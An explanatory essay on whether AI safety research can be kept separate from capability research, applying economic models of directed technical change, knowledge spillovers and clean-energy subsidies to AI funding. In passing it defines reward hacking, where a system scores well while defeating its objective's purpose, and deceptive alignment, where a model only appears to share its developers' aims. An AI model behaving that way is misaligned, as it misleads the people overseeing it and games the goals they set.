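# Can AI safety knowledge be separated from AI capability knowledge?

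## What would it mean for safety and capability knowledge to be separate?

AI safety research is meant to reduce the harm that AI systems cause. Capability research is meant to expand or improve what they can do. Governments, foundations and companies that worry about advanced AI often try to shift money and people towards safety research, expecting this to narrow the gap between safety and capability knowledge. They are assuming that safety research produces mostly safety knowledge and does not also make AI systems more powerful. Economists make a parallel assumption when they model how taxes and subsidies steer inventors from fossil fuels to clean energy. Their theory, directed technical change, deals with how innovators choose which technologies to improve and how policy alters that choice. The assumption that research in one field adds only to that field's knowledge is called separability.

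Safety research grew out of philosophy. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who treated superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, and then to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical agenda that gave engineers problems they could work on. These included reward hacking, where a system scores well on its objective while defeating the objective's purpose, and robustness when conditions differ from those in training. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides the field into robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (spotting them), alignment (making the system itself less hazardous) and systemic safety (reducing risks in the surrounding institutions). The field is small, accounting for at most about 2 percent of AI publications according to *Misalignment or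 misuse?* (2025).

Hendrycks and Mazeika use "general capabilities" to mean things like accuracy on typical tasks, decision-making in typical environments and reasoning on typical problems. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and steering a model's internal states, gives a longer list in an appendix questionnaire on the balance between safety and capability. That list includes prediction, efficiency and planning, but also helpfulness and executing clear instructions. Much alignment work aims at those last two, so the definitions of safety and capability already overlap.

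The two kinds of research arguably differ in nature. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that mainstream AI research has to show what a system can do, whereas alignment research has to show what nobody can make it do. For a safety claim, the 0.1 percent of benchmark cases that failed are more informative than the score of 99.9 percent. The standards of proof therefore differ, but the know-how might still be the same, because a technique that removes the last 0.1 percent of failures may also turn a demonstration into a product.

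### The steering argument

Differential technological development is the strategy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced it in response to the weakness of bans. Bostrom argued that somebody will probably develop any technology with large commercial potential, and that a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots, for example, could destroy humanity. But people can influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He argued that vaccines, sensors and protective gear should come before biological weapons, and defences against nanotechnology before its offensive use. He called work that advances offence and defence equally "neutral" from a security perspective, an early acknowledgement that some research is neither clearly protective nor clearly dangerous.

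As applied to AI research, the argument has three steps.

1. Research responds to incentives.
2. Funders and governments can set incentives that favour protective work.
3. Protective work then gains on dangerous work.

The evidence for the first step is good, at least outside AI. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012) cite a study of air conditioners which found that innovation made them cheaper while energy prices were stable and more efficient after oil prices rose. They also cite patent data from 1970 to 1994 showing that energy prices drove energy-saving inventions. In *Differential Technology Development*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg writes that academic research follows funding "readily (perhaps too readily)".

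Setting the right incentives is harder, since somebody has to know in advance which work will reduce risk. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) conclude that this requires the ability to anticipate a technology's effects and the power to alter its timing, and that both are sometimes achievable. They point to government research budgets, regulation and philanthropy as the means of influencing development.

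The last step looks like arithmetic and tends to get the least attention. It relies on each field having its own knowledge stock, the accumulated know-how that later innovation in that field builds on. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a scientist chooses between clean and dirty technology, and a success improves a machine only in the chosen sector. Because the two stocks are separate, a scientist who changes sides adds to one and stops adding to the other.

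Separation fails where there are cross-sector spillovers, in which knowledge produced in one field makes research in another more productive. Donald (2025), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, gives the example of the modern solar cell, whose inventors at Bell Labs used knowledge of silicon from earlier semiconductor research. He observes that models of directed innovation typically omit these spillovers.

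Suppose a grant programme leaves the stock of safety knowledge 10 percent larger than it would have been. If safety and capability knowledge are separable, the stock of capability knowledge is unchanged, and safety knowledge gains 10 percent relative to it. If the programme also enlarges capability knowledge by 4 percent, the relative gain shrinks to just under 6 percent, and the world also has more capable systems. If capability knowledge grows by 10 percent, there is no relative gain, and if it grows by more, the grant has helped capability more than safety. In all these cases the researchers took the funding and did the work the funder wanted, so any failure in the argument is at its final step.

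People often write about AI as if that step were safe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes technical safety research as advancing a "safety range" and frontier research as advancing a "capability frontier". It describes no way for safety research to advance the frontier. Sandberg likewise finds the application to AI "very clear", which is to get alignment methods before powerful AI arrives. But he warns that the strategy is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and mixed, and AI is one of the most general-purpose technologies.

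His own classification suggests why safety knowledge is hard to separate from capability knowledge in AI. He distinguishes three kinds of technology. Substitute technologies replace a risky technology, defensive technologies reduce its danger from outside without changing it, and safety technologies modify it. Solar power is a substitute for coal, while carbon capture is a safety technology because it changes the coal plant. Most technical AI safety research resembles carbon capture because alignment researchers alter the system they are worried about, and they need to understand how it works to do so. Separability is much easier to believe in the case of solar power, which is the economists' usual example.

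### Four routes from safety work to capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externalities" for cases where improving a model on a safety measure also raises its general capabilities. More broadly, a capability externality is any advance in AI capabilities that safety research causes as a side effect. This can happen in four ways.

1. **Reuse.** The work yields a method that capability researchers take up. For example, better ways of learning a goal from human judgements, a component of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), help with any task whose goal is hard to write down.
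2. **Product.** The work makes the system itself better at its job. For example, training a model to be truthful can make more of its answers correct.
3. **Investment.** The work makes deployment more profitable and so draws in money. For example, a company stops its coding agent from deleting customers' files, sells more subscriptions and buys more computing power.
4. **Permission.** The work meets a condition for continuing development. For example, a company that has promised not to train a larger model before it can test for dangerous behaviour builds the test, and then trains the larger model.

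Researchers sometimes describe the reuse route in their own papers. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from human feedback, includes a section on how the work bears on capabilities. The researchers hope to make RLHF more capable so that it can help with hard-to-specify tasks such as alignment research. They concede that the same improvement, better reward modelling (teaching a system to predict which outputs people will approve of), may also bring further capability gains in leading systems and hasten the risks they want to prevent. Of the four routes, reuse fits the economists' definition of a spillover most exactly, since knowledge passes from one group of researchers to another.

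How strongly the product route operates depends a good deal on how a project is framed, so two projects on truthfulness or human values may differ widely in how much they advance capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often the answer is right) and honesty. Improving accuracy improves capabilities, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty. They treat human preferences the same way. Users prefer smarter assistants, so training a model on users' preferences about summaries and code partly trains it to be smarter. A researcher who wants less of that side effect could model more enduring values instead, such as friendship or knowledge.

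Investment and permission work through people's decisions, so they would operate even if safety and capability knowledge had nothing in common. A safeguard of no technical interest to capability researchers can still open a market. Reassurance alone may be enough to speed up development. *Representation Engineering* notes that its work could make people less concerned about deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and that companies or countries might then race harder. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider a related objection, that safety work creates a false sense of safety and brings deployment forward. They reply that many companies clearly lacked credible safety efforts, so this was a problem to guard against in future. That reply rests on the state of the industry in 2022, and it weakens as companies build visible safety teams.

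The permission route is the hardest to judge. *Against racing to AGI* holds that developers must restrain themselves whenever the capability frontier is about to pass the safety range. If they do, each advance in safety research allows some capability progress that would otherwise have waited. But a precaution is supposed to work this way, with development proceeding once the safeguard exists. If developers would have gone ahead anyway, the safety research allowed no extra progress, and any protection it gives is a net benefit. The worrying case is in between, where a company waits for safety research but sets a lower standard than society would. It may do so because it bears only a small part of the loss from a catastrophe, and safety research may be just good enough to meet that lower standard.

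The four routes also differ in how easy they are to detect. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers check for externalities by measuring whether a safety method raises scores that track general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet (a standard image-recognition test) or reward in Atari games. This is a sensible test for the product route, but it can detect only some reuse, because reuse may happen years later in someone else's system, and it cannot detect investment or permission at all. A method that passes this test does not directly make the model smarter, but it may still have capability externalities through the other routes.

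### Entanglement and mislabelling

All four routes start from work that reduces some harm. Safety and capability are entangled when the same work advances both. Mislabelling capability work as safety work is a different problem. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) names this practice and explains how benchmarks make it possible. If larger models score higher on a "safety" benchmark just because they are larger, a developer can train a bigger model and announce progress on safety. One benchmark the paper examines, MT-Bench, measures how well a chat model's answers match human preferences. Its scores had a 78.7 percent correlation with the models' general capabilities, higher than the 67.5 percent average correlation among ordinary capability benchmarks.

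This kind of correlation shows that a measure can be abused. It can't be used to distinguish mislabelling from entanglement, because it compares finished models and doesn't measure what any research project contributed to them. A funder can cut mislabelled work without losing any safety benefit, and a better benchmark may be enough to expose it. But if the work is entangled, cutting it to avoid the capability gains also gives up real protection, and better labelling doesn't remove that trade-off.

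Ren and colleagues define AI safety as a set of research goals that are "empirically separable" from general capability advances. This definition makes safety separable by construction, so the open question becomes how much of what people now call safety research meets it. If safety research is instead defined by its purpose, whether it can be separated from capabilities remains an open question. That definition can also include a project that would fail Ren and colleagues' test but still prevent harm.

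### Degrees and directions

Separation is a matter of degree. Even in energy, it depends on how far one traces the links between patents. *Knowledge spillovers between clean and dirty technologies* reports that fewer than a tenth of clean patents cite a dirty patent directly, but nearly two thirds have an indirect link to one. In AI, Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, which lets a system flag inputs unlike any it has processed before. Among ordinary image models, the more accurate ones also detect anomalies better, but some methods improved detection without substantially raising accuracy. A particular method can therefore be nearly separate from capability even when progress on its topic as a whole tracks capability.

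Separability can also fail because capability research affects safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika list several cases. Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of data, makes models both more accurate and more robust. A better internal model of the world makes an agent more competent and may make it less likely to cause unintended damage. But capability gains can also reduce safety. Ren and colleagues point out that more capable systems have fewer random accidents but can do more harm when used maliciously.

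Safety work can also reduce capability, which researchers call a safety tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests whether adding synthetic data to a model's early training improves its later alignment. It counts both lost performance and difficulty of implementation as part of the tax, and reports only a marginal loss of general capability from its own method. Developers are more likely to adopt a technique when the tax is low. This puts safety researchers in an awkward position, because low-tax techniques are also the ones that most readily make a product more profitable.

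Part of the disagreement comes from the word "capability", which can mean what a system is able to do or what a person can get done with it. Defenders of alignment research rely on the first meaning when they say that alignment concerns "aimability", how readily people can direct a system towards a goal, and does not change what the system can do. On the second meaning, making a system easier to direct increases capability, whoever directs it. One consequence, according to *Misalignment or misuse?*, is that some current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because fine control over a system's behaviour also helps people who want to do harm with it.

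## How do economic models use separate stocks of clean and dirty knowledge?

In the 2012 model by Acemoglu and colleagues, an economy makes a single final good from two inputs, one clean and one dirty, such as renewable and fossil energy. Workers and machines produce each input, and each machine can be used in only one of the two sectors. Dirty production damages the environment, which recovers by a fixed proportion each period. If environmental quality falls to zero, it stays there, a state called an "environmental disaster".

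The models' results depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers can switch between the clean and dirty inputs. At an elasticity of 3, a 1 percent fall in the relative price of the clean input raises its relative use by about 3 percent. Inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The elasticity between renewable and coal power would be high if companies could store and transmit renewable power efficiently, since both do the same job. The elasticity would be low if switching to clean inputs meant accepting worse transport.

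### How knowledge grows

At the start of each period, every scientist chooses to do research in either the clean or the dirty sector and is randomly assigned a machine there. She succeeds with probability η, and success improves the machine's quality by a proportion γ. A successful scientist holds a patent for one period, so scientists care only about that period's profits.

The average quality of a sector's machines is its productivity, which plays the role of a knowledge stock in this model. In the clean sector it follows this rule:

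clean productivity now = (1 + γ × η × s) × clean productivity last period

Here s is the share of scientists who chose clean research. The dirty sector follows the same rule, with dirty quantities in place of clean ones. Each success multiplies the sector's existing knowledge, so the same percentage improvement adds more in the sector that is ahead. Knowledge in a sector with no scientists does not grow, whatever happens in the other sector.

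### What a scientist can earn

Scientists go where they expect the higher profit. The comparison comes down to four ratios, each of them clean over dirty:

clean profit ÷ dirty profit = research productivity × price^(1/(1−α)) × market size × past productivity

α is the weight of machines in production, which Acemoglu and colleagues set at one third in their calculations. Research productivity is the chance of success in each sector, and it drops out because they set it equal in both. A higher price for an input makes the machines that produce it more valuable, which favours the backward sector, whose input is scarcer and more expensive. Market size is the number of workers in the sector, because more workers use more machines. Past productivity favours the sector that is already ahead, for the reason given above.

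So the price effect favours the backward sector, while past productivity favours the advanced one. To see which effect is stronger, suppose clean productivity is 80, dirty productivity is 100, and the elasticity is 2.5.

1. Better machines make the dirty input cheaper, so the clean input costs about 16 percent more than the dirty one.
2. That price difference raises the relative profit from clean research by a factor of 1.25. Lower past productivity multiplies it by 0.8, and the two effects cancel exactly.
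3. Because the inputs are good substitutes, buyers turn to the cheaper one and workers follow them. The clean sector ends up with 0.8 workers for every worker in the dirty sector.
4. Clean research therefore earns only 0.8 times as much as dirty research. Every scientist chooses dirty research, and the gap is wider next period.

The cancellation in the second step holds generally in the model, apart from a small correction for improvements made during the current period. Only the effect of market size remains, so relative profit equals relative productivity raised to the power (1−α) × (elasticity − 1). That power is positive for substitutes, so profit steers research toward the more productive sector, and negative for complements, so profit steers research toward the less productive one.

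Lock-in occurs when the more advanced technology keeps attracting research, so that only a large intervention can redirect it. In the model, an economy that starts with dirty technology far enough ahead will, without intervention, do only dirty research forever. Dirty production then grows without limit and ends in disaster. At elasticities above 2.5 (with α at one third), each scientist who joins a sector also makes it more attractive to others by enlarging its market. When the two sectors are nearly equally advanced, all-clean and all-dirty research can then both be stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on expectations.

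### A subsidy over four periods

If relative profit is 0.8, the government has to top up the profits from clean research by more than 25 percent before scientists will switch to it. The table continues the example, assuming that productivity grows by 10 percent a period in whichever sector has all the scientists. This is close to the rate Acemoglu and colleagues use, 2 percent a year over five-year periods.

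| Start of period | Clean and dirty productivity, no subsidy | Profit ratio, no subsidy | Clean and dirty productivity, with subsidy | Profit ratio before the subsidy | Subsidy must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 and 100 | 0.80 | 80 and 100 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 2 | 80 and 110 | 0.73 | 88 and 100 | 0.88 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 80 and 121 | 0.66 | 96.8 and 100 | 0.97 | 3.3% |
| 4 | 80 and 133.1 | 0.60 | 106.5 and 100 | 1.06 | none needed |

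After three periods the government can end the subsidy. Clean technology is now more advanced, and the mechanism that kept scientists in dirty research keeps them in clean research. The subsidy also reduces pollution. When the model's output formula is applied to these numbers, dirty production at the start of period 4 is 9 percent below its initial level with the subsidy, and 44 percent above it without.

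If a government waits until period 4 to act, it faces a gap of 80 to 133.1, so it needs an opening subsidy of more than 66 percent and has to keep subsidising for six periods instead of three. In Acemoglu and colleagues' own calibration, the loss from delay depends heavily on the elasticity and the discount rate. Ten years of delay is equivalent to losing 8.5 percent of consumption if the elasticity is 10 and the discount rate is 0.1 percent a year, but 0.04 percent if the elasticity is 3 and the discount rate is 1.5 percent.

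The result depends on scientists choosing their sector according to profit. If they were assigned to sectors at random, a research subsidy would have no effect, and the government would need a carbon tax that rose forever to prevent disaster.

### Why the best policy also includes a carbon tax

A tax on the dirty input can redirect research without a subsidy, because it shrinks the market for dirty machines. In the example above, a tax of a little over 9 percent would redirect scientists in the first period as effectively as the 25 percent subsidy. But the tax also makes current production more expensive before clean technology is good enough to take over.

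Acemoglu and colleagues therefore find that the best policy combines a research subsidy, which steers research, with a carbon tax, which limits current pollution. A further subsidy, on the use of machines, corrects for monopoly pricing. With an elasticity of 10 and a discount rate of 1.5 percent, a government using only the carbon tax would have to start it 40 times higher. Across their four combinations of elasticity and discount rate, going without the research subsidy costs the equivalent of 1 to 3.2 percent of consumption.

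Whether these policies can be temporary depends on the elasticity. With α at one third, the threshold is 1.5. Above it, dirty production shrinks as clean technology advances, so a temporary research subsidy can prevent disaster if the environment starts in good enough condition. The best carbon tax is also temporary if the discount rate is low. Between 1 and 1.5, a subsidy still moves all the scientists to clean research, but dirty production keeps growing. One reason is that better clean technology makes the whole economy more productive, and dirty producers get their machines from that economy. Clean progress therefore helps the dirty sector even though no knowledge passes between them. In this range, only permanent regulation prevents disaster. Below 1, preventing disaster means ending economic growth.

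The optimistic conclusion depends on the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty inputs, which Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate. They argue that it should be high, since fossil and non-fossil energy do the same work, and they try values of 3 and 10. At 10, clean inputs make up 90 percent of input production within 30 years. At 3, this takes more than a century even if all research switches to clean technology immediately. With the higher discount rate, research does not switch for about 50 years, and the best carbon tax, though "temporary", rises for more than 185 years before it starts to fall.

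In another version of the model, clean technology does not replace dirty technology. There is one kind of machine, and scientists either make it more productive or make it pollute less. Subsidies for pollution-reducing research can still prevent disaster, but they have to be permanent, and they slow long-run growth by drawing scientists away from productivity. This result is harsher because the dirty technology has no clean substitute, not because knowledge flows between the two kinds of research. Each scientist still works on only one goal. Most technical AI safety research, like carbon capture, is closer to this version, so even if safety knowledge were perfectly separable, a short burst of funding might not be enough.

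### Where the model assumes separability

Two assumptions keep clean and dirty knowledge separate in the equations. First, growth in clean productivity depends on its own past level and the number of clean scientists, but not on dirty productivity. Second, each machine works in only one sector, so a better clean machine is of no direct use to a dirty producer. Applied to AI research, the first assumption excludes the reuse route, where capability researchers adopt a method from safety work, and the second excludes the product route, where safety work makes the system itself better at its job.

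Acemoglu and colleagues defend the growth rule in a footnote. They call it natural in this context because they think progress in fossil fuels does not lead directly to new renewable technology and should not be expected to. The footnote cites no evidence, and patent citations only partly support the claim. The footnote also covers only spillovers from dirty to clean knowledge. Spillovers from clean to dirty are more worrying for funders of protective research, and the growth rule excludes those too, without a stated reason. Only this exclusion keeps dirty productivity at 100 throughout the subsidy in the table.

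In the same footnote, Acemoglu and colleagues consider a looser rule, in which each sector builds on a mixture of both stocks. They say the main results still hold if clean research can substitute its own knowledge for dirty knowledge easily enough once clean technology is far ahead. This condition is needed because dirty knowledge stops growing when scientists leave the dirty sector. If clean research could not do without new dirty knowledge, clean knowledge would eventually stop growing too. This condition also covers only what clean research takes from dirty knowledge, not what dirty research might take from clean knowledge.

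Elsewhere they concede that the two technologies "appear entirely separated" in the main model, whereas in practice clean innovation may also reduce pollution from partly dirty processes. To allow for this, they reinterpret the equations so that clean and dirty technology can stand for two sets of tasks within one production process. Clean innovation then lowers the pollution of the whole process. The process uses both technologies, but each technology still builds only on its own earlier advances.

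### An earlier model in which knowledge can be shared

The looser rule comes from a more general theory in *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002), which applies the price and market size effects to any factors of production. The price effect encourages technologies that use scarce factors, and the market size effect encourages technologies that use abundant ones. Skilled and unskilled labour are the usual example. In his MIT lecture slides, *14.452 Economic Growth*, Acemoglu (2024) suggests that the market size effect may explain why so much new technology replaced skilled artisans in the nineteenth century, when the number of unskilled workers was growing quickly.

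The slides give a rule for research in which sharing is a matter of degree. Let H be the stock of technology for skilled workers and L the stock for unskilled workers. Then:

growth of H = η × H^((1+δ)/2) × L^((1−δ)/2) × scientists working on H

The rule for L is the same, with the roles of the two fields swapped. The number δ measures state dependence, which is how much a field's research productivity depends on that field's own past. At δ = 1, the other stock drops out of the equation and knowledge is fully separable, as in the 2012 model. At δ = 0, both stocks help both fields equally.

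If success rates are equal, dividing one rule by the other gives (H/L)^δ as the research productivity of a scientist in the backward field relative to one in the leading field. With stocks of H = 80 and L = 100, this ratio is 0.8 at δ = 1 and 0.89 at δ = 0.5. At δ = 0 it is 1, because both scientists draw on the same pool.

The price effect works against this. As a field pulls ahead, its output becomes cheaper, and in this model the profit from each new innovation falls in proportion to (H/L)^(−1/σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of worker. With both effects included, a lead reinforces itself only if δ is greater than 1/σ. Acemoglu reports that most estimates of σ lie between 1.4 and 2, which puts the threshold for lock-in between 0.5 and 0.71. These figures do not apply directly to energy, because skilled workers cannot become unskilled ones when the other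 field takes the lead, whereas workers in the 2012 model move freely to the leading sector and enlarge its market. Lock-in in the 2012 model can therefore persist with more sharing of knowledge.

At δ = 0, the skilled and unskilled technologies return to the same balance wherever they start, because all research goes to the one that is behind until it catches up. This prevents lock-in, but it also means that a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect. When the subsidy ends, scientists move to the technology that fell behind.

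## What changes when knowledge flows between the two sectors?

A lead in one field can reinforce itself if the two fields share no knowledge, but a subsidised lead disappears after the subsidy ends if they share everything. Donald's working paper of November 2025 examines the cases in between, using a model that includes knowledge flows and contains the 2012 model of Acemoglu and colleagues as a special case. He uses it to calculate whether dirty technology is locked in, how far a policy eventually shifts the balance towards clean technology, and how long the shift takes.

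### How a lagging technology catches up

In Donald's model, scientists in a backward field get more done, because they can borrow what scientists elsewhere have already worked out. Two numbers measure the flows:

- φcd is the percentage by which clean research becomes more productive when dirty knowledge grows by 1 percent.
- φdc is the percentage by which dirty research becomes more productive when clean knowledge grows by 1 percent.

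Total spillovers, written Φ, are the sum of the two. In the version with two technologies, Φ determines how a gap between the knowledge stocks affects research:

clean research productivity ÷ dirty research productivity = (dirty knowledge ÷ clean knowledge)^Φ

With a clean stock of 80 and a dirty stock of 100, scientists are equally productive in both fields if Φ is 0. If Φ is 0.8, scientists in the clean field are about 20 percent more productive than those in the dirty field. In Acemoglu's sharing rule, Φ equals 1 − δ, where δ measures state dependence, so a higher Φ means less state dependence.

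The two flows can be added together, even though one helps clean research and the other helps dirty research, because both favour whichever field is behind. Donald assumes that scientists gain more from the other field the further it is ahead of their own. When clean technology lags, clean scientists have a lot to borrow and dirty scientists have little. Once clean technology leads, the reverse is true.

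### The condition for lock-in

A technological lead also brings a larger market, which attracts scientists. Lock-in depends on which effect is stronger, and in the two-technology version it occurs when

Φ < η × (1−α) × (σ−1)

Two of these letters had different meanings in the 2012 model. Here η measures how much innovation rises with the number of scientists. At 0.5, doubling the scientists in a field raises its output of innovations by only about 41 percent, because some of them duplicate each other's work. α is the share of production that comes from raw inputs such as fuel, so 1−α is the share that research can improve. σ is the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty goods.

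If dirty technology moves another 1 percent ahead, its larger market raises the relative profit from dirty research by (1−α) × (σ−1) percent. The higher profit draws in scientists, and η determines how many extra innovations they produce. The longer lead also lowers the relative productivity of dirty research by Φ percent. If this loss is too small to offset the gain from the larger market, the lead keeps growing.

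Without spillovers, the lock-in condition holds for any two substitutes, which is why Acemoglu and colleagues concluded that only a large intervention could redirect research. If η and α are both 0.5 and σ is 3, the right-hand side of the condition is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, so spillovers above 0.5 prevent lock-in.

### How far and how fast policy moves the balance

Without lock-in, the ratio of clean to dirty knowledge settles at a steady state in which both stocks grow at the same rate. Policy can shift that steady state. Donald's amplification term, M, measures how strongly it does so:

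M = 1 ÷ (Φ − η × (1−α) × (σ−1))

If a subsidy raises the relative reward for clean research by some percentage, the ratio changes in the long run by roughly η × M times that percentage. A carbon price also changes the ratio, but the percentage it adds to the cost of dirty inputs is first multiplied by α × (σ−1). In this example α × (σ−1) is 1, so making dirty inputs 10 percent more expensive has the same effect as a 10 percent subsidy.

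The transition term, J, gives the share of the distance to the steady state that remains after one period. With g as the growth rate of both technologies,

J = (1 − η − g × Φ) ÷ (1 − η − g × η × (1−α) × (σ−1))

If J is 0.99, the economy covers 1 percent of the remaining distance each period. If J is above 1, the distance grows, which is lock-in. The half-life is the number of periods needed to cover half the distance.

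The table applies these formulas with 2 percent growth per period, starting levels of 80 for clean knowledge and 100 for dirty knowledge, and equal input costs. The subsidy is permanent, and its gains are measured against the path without a subsidy.

| Total spillovers Φ | M | J | Half-life | Clean knowledge per 100 of dirty after 57 periods, no policy | Gain in the ratio from a 10% subsidy after 10 periods | Gain in the long run |
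|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | lock-in | 1.012 | none | 64 | 2.1% | dirty still wins |
| 0.8 | 3.3 | 0.988 | 57 periods | 90 | 1.9% | 17% |
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.971 | 24 periods | 96 | 1.7% | 7% |

With spillovers of 0.2, clean technology falls further behind unless the government subsidises clean research. A subsidy of a little over 14 percent is enough to tip the economy into clean growth. With spillovers of 0.8 or 1.2, clean technology catches up without a subsidy, and even a small one changes the final balance. Stronger spillovers therefore make redirection faster but smaller. Donald describes this as a policy trade-off between rapid change in the short run and large change in the long run.

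The half-life can mislead, however, because it measures how quickly the ratio completes half of its total change, not how large that change is. A 10 percent subsidy improves the ratio by 0.19 percent in the first period at all three levels of spillovers. After that, the gain compounds if spillovers are weak and fades if they are strong. At any later date, the subsidy has therefore raised the ratio less where spillovers are stronger.

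The gain also fades if the government ends the subsidy. The ratio drifts back towards its old steady state, losing half the gain in 57 periods when Φ is 0.8 and in 24 when it is 1.2. Donald therefore recommends steady, permanent support where spillovers exist, instead of a temporary push.

Two other forces work through the same formulas. If ideas become harder to find as a field advances, the lagging technology benefits as it would from larger spillovers. Learning by doing, where producers improve through practice, helps the leader as a higher elasticity of substitution would, because the technology with the larger market gets more practice. Many people credit learning by doing with making solar power cheap. In Donald's model, it cannot get a lagging technology started, but it can extend that technology's lead once it is ahead.

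### The estimates for transport and electricity

Whether real economies are locked in depends on the sizes of these numbers. Donald estimates the flows from American patents, measuring how much one field learns from another by the share of its citations that go to that field. He covers clean and dirty transport, clean and dirty electricity generation, and a category for everything else. He sets η at 0.5 and α at 0.4, and takes an elasticity of 1.86 from an earlier study of electricity.

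With five technologies, J becomes a matrix, and its largest eigenvalue, which measures how slowly gaps close, plays the same role. Spillovers lower this eigenvalue from 1.01, just above the threshold for lock-in, to 0.992, just below it.

Donald checks the model against the 2010s. Hybrid and electric vehicles rose from 2.4 to 9.8 percent of new light vehicles in the United States, and non-fossil sources rose from 30.1 to 39 percent of electricity generation. The model closely reproduces both increases, although he chose no parameter to fit them. Without spillovers, it wrongly predicts that dirty technology would have become more entrenched. One decade is a short test of a process that takes most of a century, and foreign subsidies might also explain the progress. Donald replies that solar prices had been falling steadily for about half a century before Germany and China introduced large subsidies.

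Donald's elasticity estimate is a weaker point. He calculates that lock-in returns if the elasticity rises to 2.43, or if spillovers fall to about 60 percent of his estimate. Acemoglu and colleagues used elasticities of 3 and 10, and his model would also be locked in at those values. His elasticity figure comes from electricity alone, and he applies it to transport because estimates for energy more broadly are similar. The disagreement about whether a big push is necessary is therefore about how easily buyers can switch as well as how much knowledge the fields share.

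He then simulates a reform that combines a carbon price of $51 a tonne with a clean research subsidy equivalent to a 30 percent tax credit. The table shows changes in emissions relative to the same year without the reform.

| | No spillovers | Estimated spillovers | Doubled spillovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run gain in clean relative to dirty technology, transport | none | 92.3% | 29.6% |
| Long-run gain, electricity | unlimited | 98.5% | 33.8% |
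| Half-life, transport | none | 83 years | 18 years |
| Half-life, electricity | none | 97 years | 22 years |
| Change in emissions in 2035 | −39.4% | −47% | −49.7% |
| Change in emissions in 2060 | −42.4% | −53% | −50.8% |

Donald gives the gains in log points, which understate large changes. The gain of 92.3 for transport means that the ratio of clean to dirty technology ends up about 2.5 times as high, and the gain of 98.5 for electricity means about 2.7 times as high. Without spillovers, the same reform shifts electricity to clean growth but not transport, where clean technology starts much further behind. Doubling the spillovers cuts emissions slightly more in 2035 but less in 2060, by which time dirty technology has benefited from clean advances.

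Spillovers also change the best subsidies. Donald measures these against the "common innovation wedge", the gap between private and social returns that applies to every technology because inventors capture only part of the value they create. Without spillovers, the best subsidy starts at 347.5 percent of that wedge for clean transport and 210.4 percent for clean electricity, then declines over a century. With spillovers, it averages only 38.4 percent for transport and 66 percent for electricity over the first century. The government doesn't need to concentrate on clean research early, because research in many fields contributes to future clean technology. These figures assume that polluters pay for the full damage they cause, but Donald finds that a big push is still unwarranted when they don't.

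### What other models with spillovers find

Fried (2018), in *Climate Policy and Innovation*, uses historical oil shocks to set the parameters of a model with fossil, green and non-energy research. She finds that the carbon tax needed is 19.2 percent smaller when innovation responds to it. Çayır (2025) writes in the review *Directed Technical Change for Green Economy* that Fried included spillovers because models without them put all energy innovation into one type of energy, contrary to the data. In Fried's model, the tax raises green innovation by about 50 percent and cuts fossil innovation by about 60 percent within 20 years, but research continues in both fields. Donald, who estimates the strength of the spillovers, points out that Fried assumed it.

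Hart (2019), in *To Everything There Is a Season*, reaches a different conclusion about subsidies. In his model, subsidies for clean research start large and then decline, while emissions taxes keep rising. Donald counts Hart's paper among those in which spillovers help to stabilise the balance between technologies, so spillovers do not by themselves rule out large early subsidies. Hart also finds that subsidising research alone achieves 36 percent of the potential benefits, while taxing emissions alone achieves 91 percent. If that result holds more widely, steering research is a poor substitute for limiting the harm directly.

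A protective field can also catch up by learning from outside both sectors, without relying on the technology it is meant to replace. In *Directed Technical Change with Capital-Embodied Technologies*, Lennox and Witajewski leave out flows between clean and dirty technology, which they expect to be weak, and let both sectors learn from an outside frontier that represents technologies using little energy. In their model, this lowers the optimal taxes and subsidies and reduces warming. Donald's estimates include a similar source, because patents in all four energy and transport fields cite general technology extensively. The catch-up in his results therefore need not come from dirty technology alone.

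### Does the result carry over to AI?

If safety is treated as the clean technology in Donald's model and capability as the dirty one, capability knowledge would help safety research catch up. A modest funding programme could therefore shift the balance towards safety, but any lead safety gained would be limited and would fade when the funding stopped. Several features of the model make these conclusions uncertain.

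Donald's model assumes that the total number of scientists is fixed. Every scientist who moves into clean research leaves dirty research, so the move advances clean technology and slows dirty technology. Suppose 90 researchers work on capability and 10 on safety, with η at 0.5. Moving 10 from capability to safety raises safety innovation by 41 percent and cuts capability innovation by almost 6 percent, before any spillovers. If a foundation instead recruits 10 safety researchers from physics, safety innovation rises just as much, but capability research doesn't slow down. If safer products attract investment that pays for 10 more capability researchers, capability innovation rises by about 5 percent. The model excludes this last case because better technology can change where scientists work but not how many there are.

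Another assumption is that harm comes only from using dirty inputs. A coal plant design causes no pollution until someone burns coal in a plant built from it. Dirty knowledge can therefore keep growing while emissions fall. With a carbon price in place, some dirty research can remain useful even after dirty technology has left production, because clean scientists build on it. Knowledge that flows into dirty technology is even a benefit when polluters pay for their damage. A safety funder would consider the equivalent flow into capability research harmful, unless some other policy reliably controlled what people did with the resulting systems.

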